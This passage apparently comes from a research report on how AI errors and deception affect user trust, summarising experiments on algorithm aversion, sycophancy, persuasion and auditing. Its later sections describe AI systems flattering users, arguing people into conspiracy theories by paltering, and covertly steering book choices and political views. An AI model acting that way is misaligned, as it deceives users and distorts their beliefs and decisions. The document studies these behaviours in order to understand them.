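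Other differences between controllers and householders should make householders more likely to ignore warnings. A controller can check an alert by looking at the screen, while a family may have no safe way to check whether a tornado is coming. The share of warnings that prove true for the family is also lower than the official figures imply, because a warning counts as true if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, even miles from their house. They may experience nearly every warning as a false alarm, even when forecasters were right.

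Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but then they miss more tornadoes. They were already warning less and missing more by 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his earlier work with Sutter suggests that the net benefit may be small. They found that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by improving one and worsening the other.

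### Abandoning a forecaster after seeing it err

People can also stop following advice that is better than any alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts and then choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Participants in some of the studies predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates, and in others they ranked US states by the number of airline passengers. Before choosing, participants saw the results of the model's practice forecasts, their own, both or neither.

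The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states. Yet in each of the four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The 741 people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

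In the first study, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own results lowered participants' confidence in themselves much less, from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own, which were larger. The model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38, so a typical participant who rejected the model gave up more than a fifth of the bonus its forecasts would have earned.

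However, more than eight in ten of the model's forecasts missed the right answer by more than five percentiles. Each forecast within that range earned $1, and the model averaged $1.78 over ten forecasts. People who saw this may have concluded that the task was close to guesswork and that their own guess was as good as any. They might not react the same way to a system that is right 95% of the time.

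The effect was also uneven. In the first airline study, participants who had seen the model beat them were not significantly less likely to choose it than those who had not seen it perform (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found a clear effect (p = 0.002).

Later research narrowed the claim. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people with no experience of an adviser's accuracy often gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Dietvorst and colleagues had found aversion mainly after people saw the model err. Dietvorst and colleagues also reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust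 its forecasts, even slightly. Part of the original aversion may therefore have come from having to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

Chatbot users rarely face that choice, since they can accept one answer and reject the next. Unlike participants in the practice rounds, they also usually don't learn the right answer afterwards. They may therefore keep the high opinion of algorithms that Logg and colleagues observed, no matter how often the advice is wrong.

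## Whether one AI system's failure counts against the others

The people who abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it err would have lost more if they had also abandoned other models that had made no mistakes. In the first section's pooling example, users ignored honest system A because they could not tell its statements from B's. Several experiments have tested whether people judge one system by another's behavior even when they know the two are separate.

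### An algorithm in Arkansas and an algorithm in Kentucky

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In most of the studies, participants read a story about a public service failure in which either an algorithm or a person had made the mistake. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make the same kind of mistake elsewhere, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

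The first story was about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Readers who blamed an algorithm for the cut rated an algorithm in Kentucky 5.32 on average, while readers who blamed a person rated a person in Kentucky 4.84. The corresponding averages were 4.81 and 4.30 in a sample matched to the US population, which read a story about social security payments, and 5.30 and 4.78 among people with a background in technology, who read one about false accusations of fraud.

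Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another, which they call *algorithmic transference*. The effect was consistent but modest. A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions made no difference.

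Everyone who rated the second algorithm in these studies had first read about a failure, so the half-point gap could include an existing suspicion of algorithms. A later study with 403 people makes this less likely. Some of them also read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms "share very few similarities". Participants who didn't read this passage rated the second algorithm at 5.28 and the second person at 4.39. Among those who did, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the passage, so participants do seem to have been treating the algorithms as alike. But the passage was close to an instruction not to generalise, and a subtler cue, such as a different company's logo, might have much less effect.

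In another study, 502 people rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of work were to one another. The ratings averaged 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after judging the second system, so some may have described algorithms as alike to fit the answer they had just given.

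The same 502 people took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those with high scores generalised as much as those with low scores. Longoni and colleagues caution that the test did not cover everyday experience with products such as Alexa and Siri. In a separate study, people who were uneasy about new technology generalised more.

Participants rated a mistake by the second algorithm as less likely when it would only assist a person who made the final decision (4.30) than when it would decide alone (5.39). Longoni and colleagues think the human's presence stops people from grouping the system with the one that failed. Participants may also have expected the human to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

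Three of the studies asked people how likely they were to apply for a service themselves, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), so higher numbers mean more reluctance.

| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Benefits for families with children | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer complaints | 4.36 | 3.56 |

These answers are closer to measuring reliance than ratings of someone else's algorithm are, but they still only describe what people intend to do about an imagined need. Most of the extra reluctance also seems to have had little to do with transference, since the expectation that the second algorithm would make mistakes accounted for only 24% to 30% of it. The rest may be because people object to letting an algorithm decide such matters at all.

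Separate brand names may not stop one chatbot company's failure from counting against another. In a further study, participants rated the risk of a second failure at 5.14 when they read that an algorithm was to blame, 4.46 when it was a person and 4.21 when it was a brand. But they assumed that people had made the brand's decisions, whereas a chatbot company's customers know that the product is an AI system.

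### An assistant called Ezal

The public services in these stories made errors, whereas Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested deliberate wrongdoing in *The AI Double Standard*. One group read about an office assistant that disrupted its colleagues' work by downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. A comparison group read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Unlike the benefits studies, this design shows how much the misconduct itself changed people's opinions.

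In the first experiment, with 720 people, the culprit was either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant. Participants rated both the culprit and other assistants of the same kind. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how much the misconduct raised ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how likely each was to act immorally.

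| Culprit | Rise for the culprit | Group | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 |
| Human assistant | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | All AIs | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | All humans | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the AI's misconduct made people think worse of all AIs, while the human's misconduct barely changed their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

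People may have had a good reason to generalize more from the AI's misconduct than from the human's. A single case should change an opinion more when there is less evidence behind it. Everyone has met many humans, so one more bad one adds little to what they know. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people have too little experience of AIs to have settled moral opinions about them. Participants who read the harmless version thought humans much more likely to do wrong, rating humans in general at 4.05 and AIs in general at 2.51. Even after the AI's misconduct, the rating of AIs was 3.61, still below the 4.15 that participants gave humans after the human's misconduct.

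The experiments measured moral attitudes. Participants rated, for example, whether an AI would rescue someone at risk to itself, but they did not decide whether to act on its advice.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) looked more directly at willingness to use other systems, in a survey-based experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people were less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the poor performance lowered "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

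*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* also found, in four experiments, that people generalise AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. It traces this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes, rather than to a belief that all AI systems are alike. If this is right, showing people that a developer has fixed the fault should help more than telling them who built each system, which should help if people think the systems are alike.

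Both beliefs could weaken as AI becomes more familiar. In two studies with 1,199 people, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* found that participants judged an algorithm's error more harshly than a person's if they had read that people usually make such decisions. If they had read that algorithms usually make them, the gap shrank or disappeared. The studies measured judgements of the person or algorithm that made the error, not of other systems. Still, they suggest that results from before chatbots were common may not apply to people who now use one every day.

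### Mistakes that no person would make

How much people infer from a failure also depends on the kind of failure. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by human standards, a tendency the paper calls *human projection*. A person who fails an easy problem is probably bad at harder ones too, so people conclude the same about an AI system. This misleads them when different problems are hard for humans and for AI.

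The first experiments used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%. ChatGPT's chance of success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. They also lowered their opinion of it more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested the idea with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges with it, in which the first three answers were useful and the last two useless. One group saw useless answers that resembled a sensible reply, and the other saw answers that other parents had rated equally useless but less reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to put the seat in the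 front or the back would be a reasonable mistake, but a discussion of baby food brands would not.

Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other group did, and their trust in it by 75% more. When offered a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the others. Those percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in the choice of link.

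This is a fairly direct case of false answers reducing the use of true ones. Users had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so parents who turned away from it because of an odd mistake were mostly turning away good advice. They may not have lost much, though, since the articles were also of good quality. Because both groups saw two useless answers, the experiment measured the effect of the mistakes' strangeness, not the whole effect of making mistakes.

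Judging AI by human standards can also lead people to rely on it too much. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI system should solve a mathematics problem. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. Some people apparently concluded from the AI's success on hard problems that it must also be better than humans at easy ones.

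Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find a similar reaction to mistakes on easy tasks but did not. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

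The two results may be compatible. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of mistakes if they can see the pattern. Their participants saw the diagrams in increasing or decreasing order of complexity, so they could easily notice where the tool failed. A parent asking about baby food, by contrast, can't tell from one answer which question the AI will get wrong next.

Participants did bid less when the tool had failed more often, averaging 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected it to keep succeeding at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. From one failure to five, bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20.

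Participants who had seen the best version of the tool bid 40% less than it was worth by this measure, while those who had seen the worst version bid only 16% less. Part of the shortfall may reflect participants' doubts about their own skill, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Even so, when people are about equally cautious with all tools, a good tool can lose the most value. That loss would come more from general wariness than from any failure they had seen.

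### From one subject to another

A chatbot answers questions on many subjects, so distrust of its answers on one subject can also spread to the others. Like vervet monkeys, people can distrust a source on one subject and still believe it on another, although they don't always judge correctly which subjects it is reliable on.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a language model's right and wrong answers across 79 tasks. The patterns were consistent enough for software to predict. As Dreyfuss and Raux describe the findings, people used a model's answers in mathematics to judge how it would do in physics, but not in literature. Such expectations can be consistent and still be wrong. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable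 ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how distrust develops. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a confidence level. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The researchers made up the questions, so participants could not know the answers and had to go by the confidence levels.

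One group saw five wrong answers in a row, all given with high confidence. For the remaining 45 questions, the confidence levels were as informative as before, but the group did not recover. Its members bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a group that had seen no such answers. They judged 78% of the answers correctly and earned 4.0 cents per question, while the other group judged 89% correctly and earned 5.2 cents.

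A participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents, so the bets measure how useful people found the confidence levels rather than how accurate they thought the system was. Five misleading signals therefore made the later, honest signals about a quarter less valuable to recipients. After only one confidently wrong answer, the drop in bets was small enough to be due to chance.

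Another version of the game mixed trivia and mathematics questions, and the confidently wrong answers were all to one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and by 0.53 cents on the other type. Participants distinguished between the two types, but more than half of the effect carried over from one to the other.

Biswas and colleagues found a similar pattern in beliefs about accuracy. Their 240 participants used what they believed was a single AI assistant for three tasks, in random order. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for finding grammar mistakes, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

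Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This could be partly because some people are optimistic about AI whatever happens. But the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted participants' starting estimates in the next when their earlier estimates were left out of the analysis. Since the order of tasks was random, experience with one task probably affected expectations of the next. These expectations affected reliance, because people who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer.

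Within each task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. One false answer from an honest system therefore damages trust less than it would under Bayes' rule, but an honest system that people already distrust needs a longer run of true answers to regain their trust.

### When it makes sense to generalise

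Biswas and colleagues hold that a rational user would start afresh with each task, so they treat any carry-over of beliefs between tasks as irrational. This standard is too strict. Starting afresh is right only if a system's accuracy at one task gives no information about its accuracy at the next, and users seldom know in advance whether it does. The participants who carried their beliefs over went wrong because the researchers had chosen the three accuracy levels, and the participants had no way of knowing this.

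Dreyfuss and Raux are more cautious about calling their participants irrational. They argue that someone who knows little about an AI system may do well to treat it like a person at first. Judging each task only by results would eventually produce more accurate beliefs, but it might take so long that people miss out on a useful system.

The same reasoning applies to separate systems. Suppose a user thinks any AI system has a 10% chance of having learned to flatter its users, and then discovers that system A has. Let c be the chance that whatever made A flatter people also determines how system B behaves, for example because both products run on the same underlying model. The chance that B flatters its users is then

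c + (1 − c) × 10%.

If the two systems have nothing in common, c is 0 and the chance stays at 10%. The chance rises to 28% if c is 20%, and to 55% if c is 50%.

How much this should affect reliance depends on the user's break-even share. Suppose a flattering system gives false answers to a tenth of the questions people ask about their own work, and other systems answer all such questions truthfully. With a 55% chance that B flatters, the user should expect 94.5% of its answers to these questions to be true. The programmer in the first section, who breaks even at 80%, can still rely on B. A user who needs 97% could act on B's unchecked answers before the discovery about A, when the expected share was 99%, but should now stop doing so.

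B's own record should soon matter more than A's failure. If the user has checked 30 of B's answers to such questions and found them all true, the chance that B flatters its users drops from 55% to about 5%, because a flattering system would pass that many checks only 4% of the time. So it is reasonable to suspect B at first, but not after 30 true answers, unless B might be giving false answers only where the user doesn't check.

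Longoni and colleagues suggest that one government algorithm's failure is weak evidence about others, because agencies either hire different contractors or build their own systems. They call people's generalisations "perhaps" unwarranted. But states could still make similar mistakes when they buy and test these systems, and a failure in Arkansas is some evidence that they do.

For chatbots, c is probably higher. Products with different names may run on the same company's model, and developers train their models in similar ways. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a common last step of training in which people rank a model's possible answers. If those people prefer to hear that they are right, several companies could independently produce models that flatter users. But a single product may also use different models for different tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that it can then be a mistake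 to distrust the product on one subject because it failed on another. So a product's name doesn't reliably show which failures should count against it.

It may also matter whether the failure was an error or a deception. Training that rewards flattery can affect answers on any subject, so a flattering answer gives users more reason to doubt a system's other answers than a bad travel plan does. If competing companies all profit from pleasing their users, users could reasonably suspect their systems too. None of these experiments compared how far distrust spreads after each kind of failure.

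None of the experiments tested whether people who catch one well-known chatbot in a falsehood rely less on a competitor's. Manoli and colleagues left systems such as ChatGPT to future research. Most of the experiments ended within a single session, and the one that followed people for three weeks involved only one chatbot. Participants who judged Kentucky's algorithm knew only that it was an algorithm, whereas someone who uses two chatbots every week has seen what both can do. One system's failure therefore probably does less harm to another that people already know well than the experiments suggest. The results may apply better to a new system, which has no record of its own and could be doubted in the way that jays doubt a strange jay's alarm.

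## Deceptive AI advice that people do not notice

Participants in the last section's experiments usually knew that a system had failed, because the researchers told them or showed them the right answer. The comparison with mimicry also depends on the deception being discovered. A bird that bites a bitter mealworm notices at once, but a chatbot user may believe a false answer for years. Users who never find out have no reason to discount the system's true statements, so deception harms them by leaving them with false beliefs instead.

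### Actual and believed honesty

How much users rely on an AI's advice depends on the share of it they believe is honest, but how much they benefit from relying on it depends on the share that is actually honest.

The programmer in the first section gains 10 minutes from a true diagnosis and loses 40 on a false one. If they believe that 95% of a system's diagnoses are true, they expect to save 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 minutes per diagnosis, so they act on all of them. If only 75% are actually true, they lose 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 10 = 2.5 minutes per diagnosis and would be better off without the system.

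The mistaken belief also makes the programmer less likely to correct it. The 3-minute test is worth doing only if fewer than 92.5% of diagnoses are true, so a programmer who believes that 95% are true will skip it. At the actual share of true diagnoses, testing every one would save 4.5 minutes per diagnosis, which is 7 minutes better than the programmer's current result.

### False explanations for news headlines

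In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to false advice that comes with reasons. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label marking the headline true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Each participant got both honest and deceptive feedback, without knowing which was which.

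In one experiment, a deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. Honest feedback from the same source still moved people towards the truth. But no group saw only honest feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the deception weakened the effect of the honest feedback.

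Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it may not mean that lies are more convincing. If most people's first ratings were roughly right, honest explanations had less to change.

Noticing faulty logic helped people reject some false headlines that the AI called true, but didn't clearly help them keep believing true headlines that it called false. An explanation is logically invalid if the AI's label wouldn't follow from it even if everything in it were true. When the AI deceived people about false headlines, invalid explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, so they probably added little to the label alone. Validity made no statistically significant difference when the deception concerned true headlines.

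Participants who saw a deceptive explanation of a false headline believed the headline more if they rated themselves as knowledgeable about its topic, by 0.18 points per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people overestimated their ability to judge the advice. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel well informed. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no harder to deceive.

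### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

A conversation gives an AI system more chances to persuade the user than a single message does, but it also gives the user more chances to become suspicious. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which was told to argue for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

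| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only true claims | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it refuted them, and the participants it misled showed little sign of noticing. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a theory, and by 0.37 points among those who heard the case against. The first group also rated the arguments as stronger, and the AI as no more biased, than the second group did.

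Yet the model made less accurate claims when it argued for the theories. An automated fact-checker gave those claims an average score of 70 out of 100, compared with 79 when the model argued against the theories. About 20% of its claims in favour scored below 40, twice the share of its claims against. Participants still trusted the AI more when it argued for the theories. Costello and colleagues plausibly suggest that this was because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against those theories was also challenging their judgement.

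Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. In about 15% of these conversations, it failed to argue for the theory at all. In the rest, its claims were about as accurate as those it used against the theories, but it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which is called *paltering*.

The honest share can be a misleading measure when a model palters. A user who checked each claim might find nearly all of them true and decide that the model was reliable, even though the claims supported a false conclusion. Checking facts one at a time would then raise the user's estimate of the honest share without making the advice safer to follow.

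### Flattery and trust

Many people may prefer a misleading system to an accurate one, even when nobody has told the system to mislead. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users when an independent judgement would serve them better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

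In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In this experiment and a similar one with imagined conflicts, people rated the flattering AI 6% to 9% higher on measures of trust and were 13% more willing to return to it. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair".

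The other chatbot disapproved of the user's conduct, so some of the gap could come from people trusting it less because it criticized them. These differences therefore don't show how much flattery increases trust compared with neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Their remaining experiment also shows why people's stated trust in advice can be a poor guide to how much it influences them. Participants read the same replies, but some thought a person had written them and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice as worse, yet flattery changed both groups' judgement of the conflict about as much.

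People also preferred a flattering AI when they could compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. So at least some of them may have wanted pleasant company and might still have gone elsewhere for facts.

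In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared users' approval with a separate measure of accuracy. They gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost anything. On a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most flattering version. On a general knowledge test without such pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

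When 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model. Their ratings of the ordinary and flattering versions did not differ significantly. The participants never saw the truthfulness test, and the policy questions had no agreed answers, so they weren't knowingly choosing falsehood. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder. Still, nothing in the conversations led them to give a lower rating to a system that abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure.

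Users can also miss sycophancy in tasks where bad advice has visible results. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used an AI assistant to find faults in machine learning programs. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions. They relied on it too much and performed poorly. Most users said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues warn that developers who train models to satisfy users immediately will make them more flattering. The share of AI statements that are honest could then fall while the share that users believe are honest rises. Naveed and Fain's results suggest a limit to this process, because making an already agreeable model more flattering did not increase users' approval of it. But their results also suggest that a company might lose some of its users' approval by making its model more accurate.

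### Hidden persuasion in shopping and politics

A company could also tell its chatbot to serve interests other than the user's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade participants to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did, and only 22% reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its aim, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 15% reported noticing bias.

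The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and described the others more briefly and with caveats. Even with a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% of users still chose one. That share was lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance.

All these experiments put people in conversations where the system had an opportunity to mislead them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) suggests that such opportunities are much rarer in ordinary use. The study gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly assigned some of them a different version. For eight weeks, this version argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.

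The chatbot had a chance to bring up the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic. It shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. The shift was apparently only slightly larger among users who did encounter the topic, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

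Users of the persuasive version trusted it as much as other participants trusted the ordinary one, and sent about as many messages. But on five-point scales, they rated it 0.12 points more biased and were 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. Some of them apparently sensed that something was wrong, and this affected their plans before it affected their stated trust. The similar number of messages is weak evidence of continued reliance, because Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

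### What people do when they find out

At the end of the study, Costello and colleagues told the participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, and then had a second AI chat correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants accepted this correction from another AI just after learning that an AI had deceived them, perhaps because the researchers vouched for it. The researchers did not ask them again how much they trusted AI in general.

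The book buyers reacted more mildly. They chose between keeping their book and taking $1, once before learning which books were sponsored and once after. About a third kept the book the first time. The second time, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among users of the search engine.

It also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Nearly three quarters of this group had chosen an unsponsored book. The discovery may therefore have made some people doubt honest descriptions, although most of those who changed their minds could have been people who had chosen sponsored books.

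Outside experiments, people have to notice false answers for themselves. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and US who said they had noticed misleading output. Afterwards, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. This may understate how many people stop, because the survey included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. Much of what respondents reported, such as oversimplified or outdated answers, would count in this report as error rather than deception.

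Interviews with 12 of the respondents in early 2024 suggest that people often respond by using AI less for particular tasks, much as vervets distrust a caller on one subject. Eight had reduced their use of ChatGPT for the task where it had misled them. Four said they trusted it less, while others had come to trust it more as they learned what it was good for. Most decided whether to check an answer based on how much was at stake.

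That rule is sensible for someone who can check. One interviewee, a solicitor, checked almost every answer but admitted to trusting ChatGPT on unfamiliar subjects. Only 8.6% of survey respondents always verified its answers. People who catch false answers mainly on familiar subjects may become more careful about those subjects but keep believing the system on the ones they know least about.

The value of discovering a deception depends on what the user does next. The table shows what happens as the programmer discovers one. The fourth column assumes that the programmer acts on every diagnosis if they believe more than 80% are true, and otherwise ignores them all.

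| Situation | Actual honest share | Believed honest share | Minutes saved per diagnosis without testing | Minutes saved per diagnosis with the 3-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest system | 95% | 95% | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Undetected deception | 75% | 95% | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Deception exposed | 75% | 75% | 0 | 4.5 |
| System fixed, reputation unchanged | 95% | 75% | 0 | 6.5 |

Exposing the deception saves the programmer 2.5 minutes per diagnosis because they stop relying on bad advice. Once the developer has fixed the system, however, the programmer loses an average of 7.5 minutes for each diagnosis they ignore. If the distrust lasts as long as the deception did, it wastes three times as much time. Testing prevents most of this loss and shows the programmer that the system has improved.

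A press report could put many users in the last row at once. It would reach people whom the system had never misled, and it might not include how common the false statements were. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone who saw those replies could tell something was wrong, but users could learn little from the incident about how often Grok misled people in less obvious ways.

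Velez and colleagues argue that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by watching for changes in a chatbot's answers to the same prompts, since the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot tells people. If auditors also estimated how often a system misleads its users, and repeated the estimate after each update, users could raise or lower their trust accordingly. Paltering would be harder to measure, because auditors would have to judge whether a set of true statements leaves a false impression.

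## Chatbots in daily use: how often they mislead, what people say and what they do

Several organisations audit chatbots, but they mostly count inaccurate or badly sourced answers and don't try to separate deception from error. Surveys show that more people use AI each year, even though many are wary of it. Most of these surveys measure how often people consult AI, and someone can consult a chatbot more often while acting on less of what it tells them. Rising use therefore doesn't rule out the idea that falsehoods lead people to ignore true statements too.

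### What the audits measure

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, one of the most recent audits of chatbots. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff checked accuracy, sourcing, balance, whether the information was current, and whether a chatbot gave the same answer each time.

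Many of the answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the main falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. These look like errors, since nobody obviously gains from them. They also follow a recognisable pattern, so a user in Scotland who knows it can check answers about recent policies and local rules and still rely on the rest. Inconsistent answers are harder to deal with, because a user who checks an answer one day learns little about the answer given on another.

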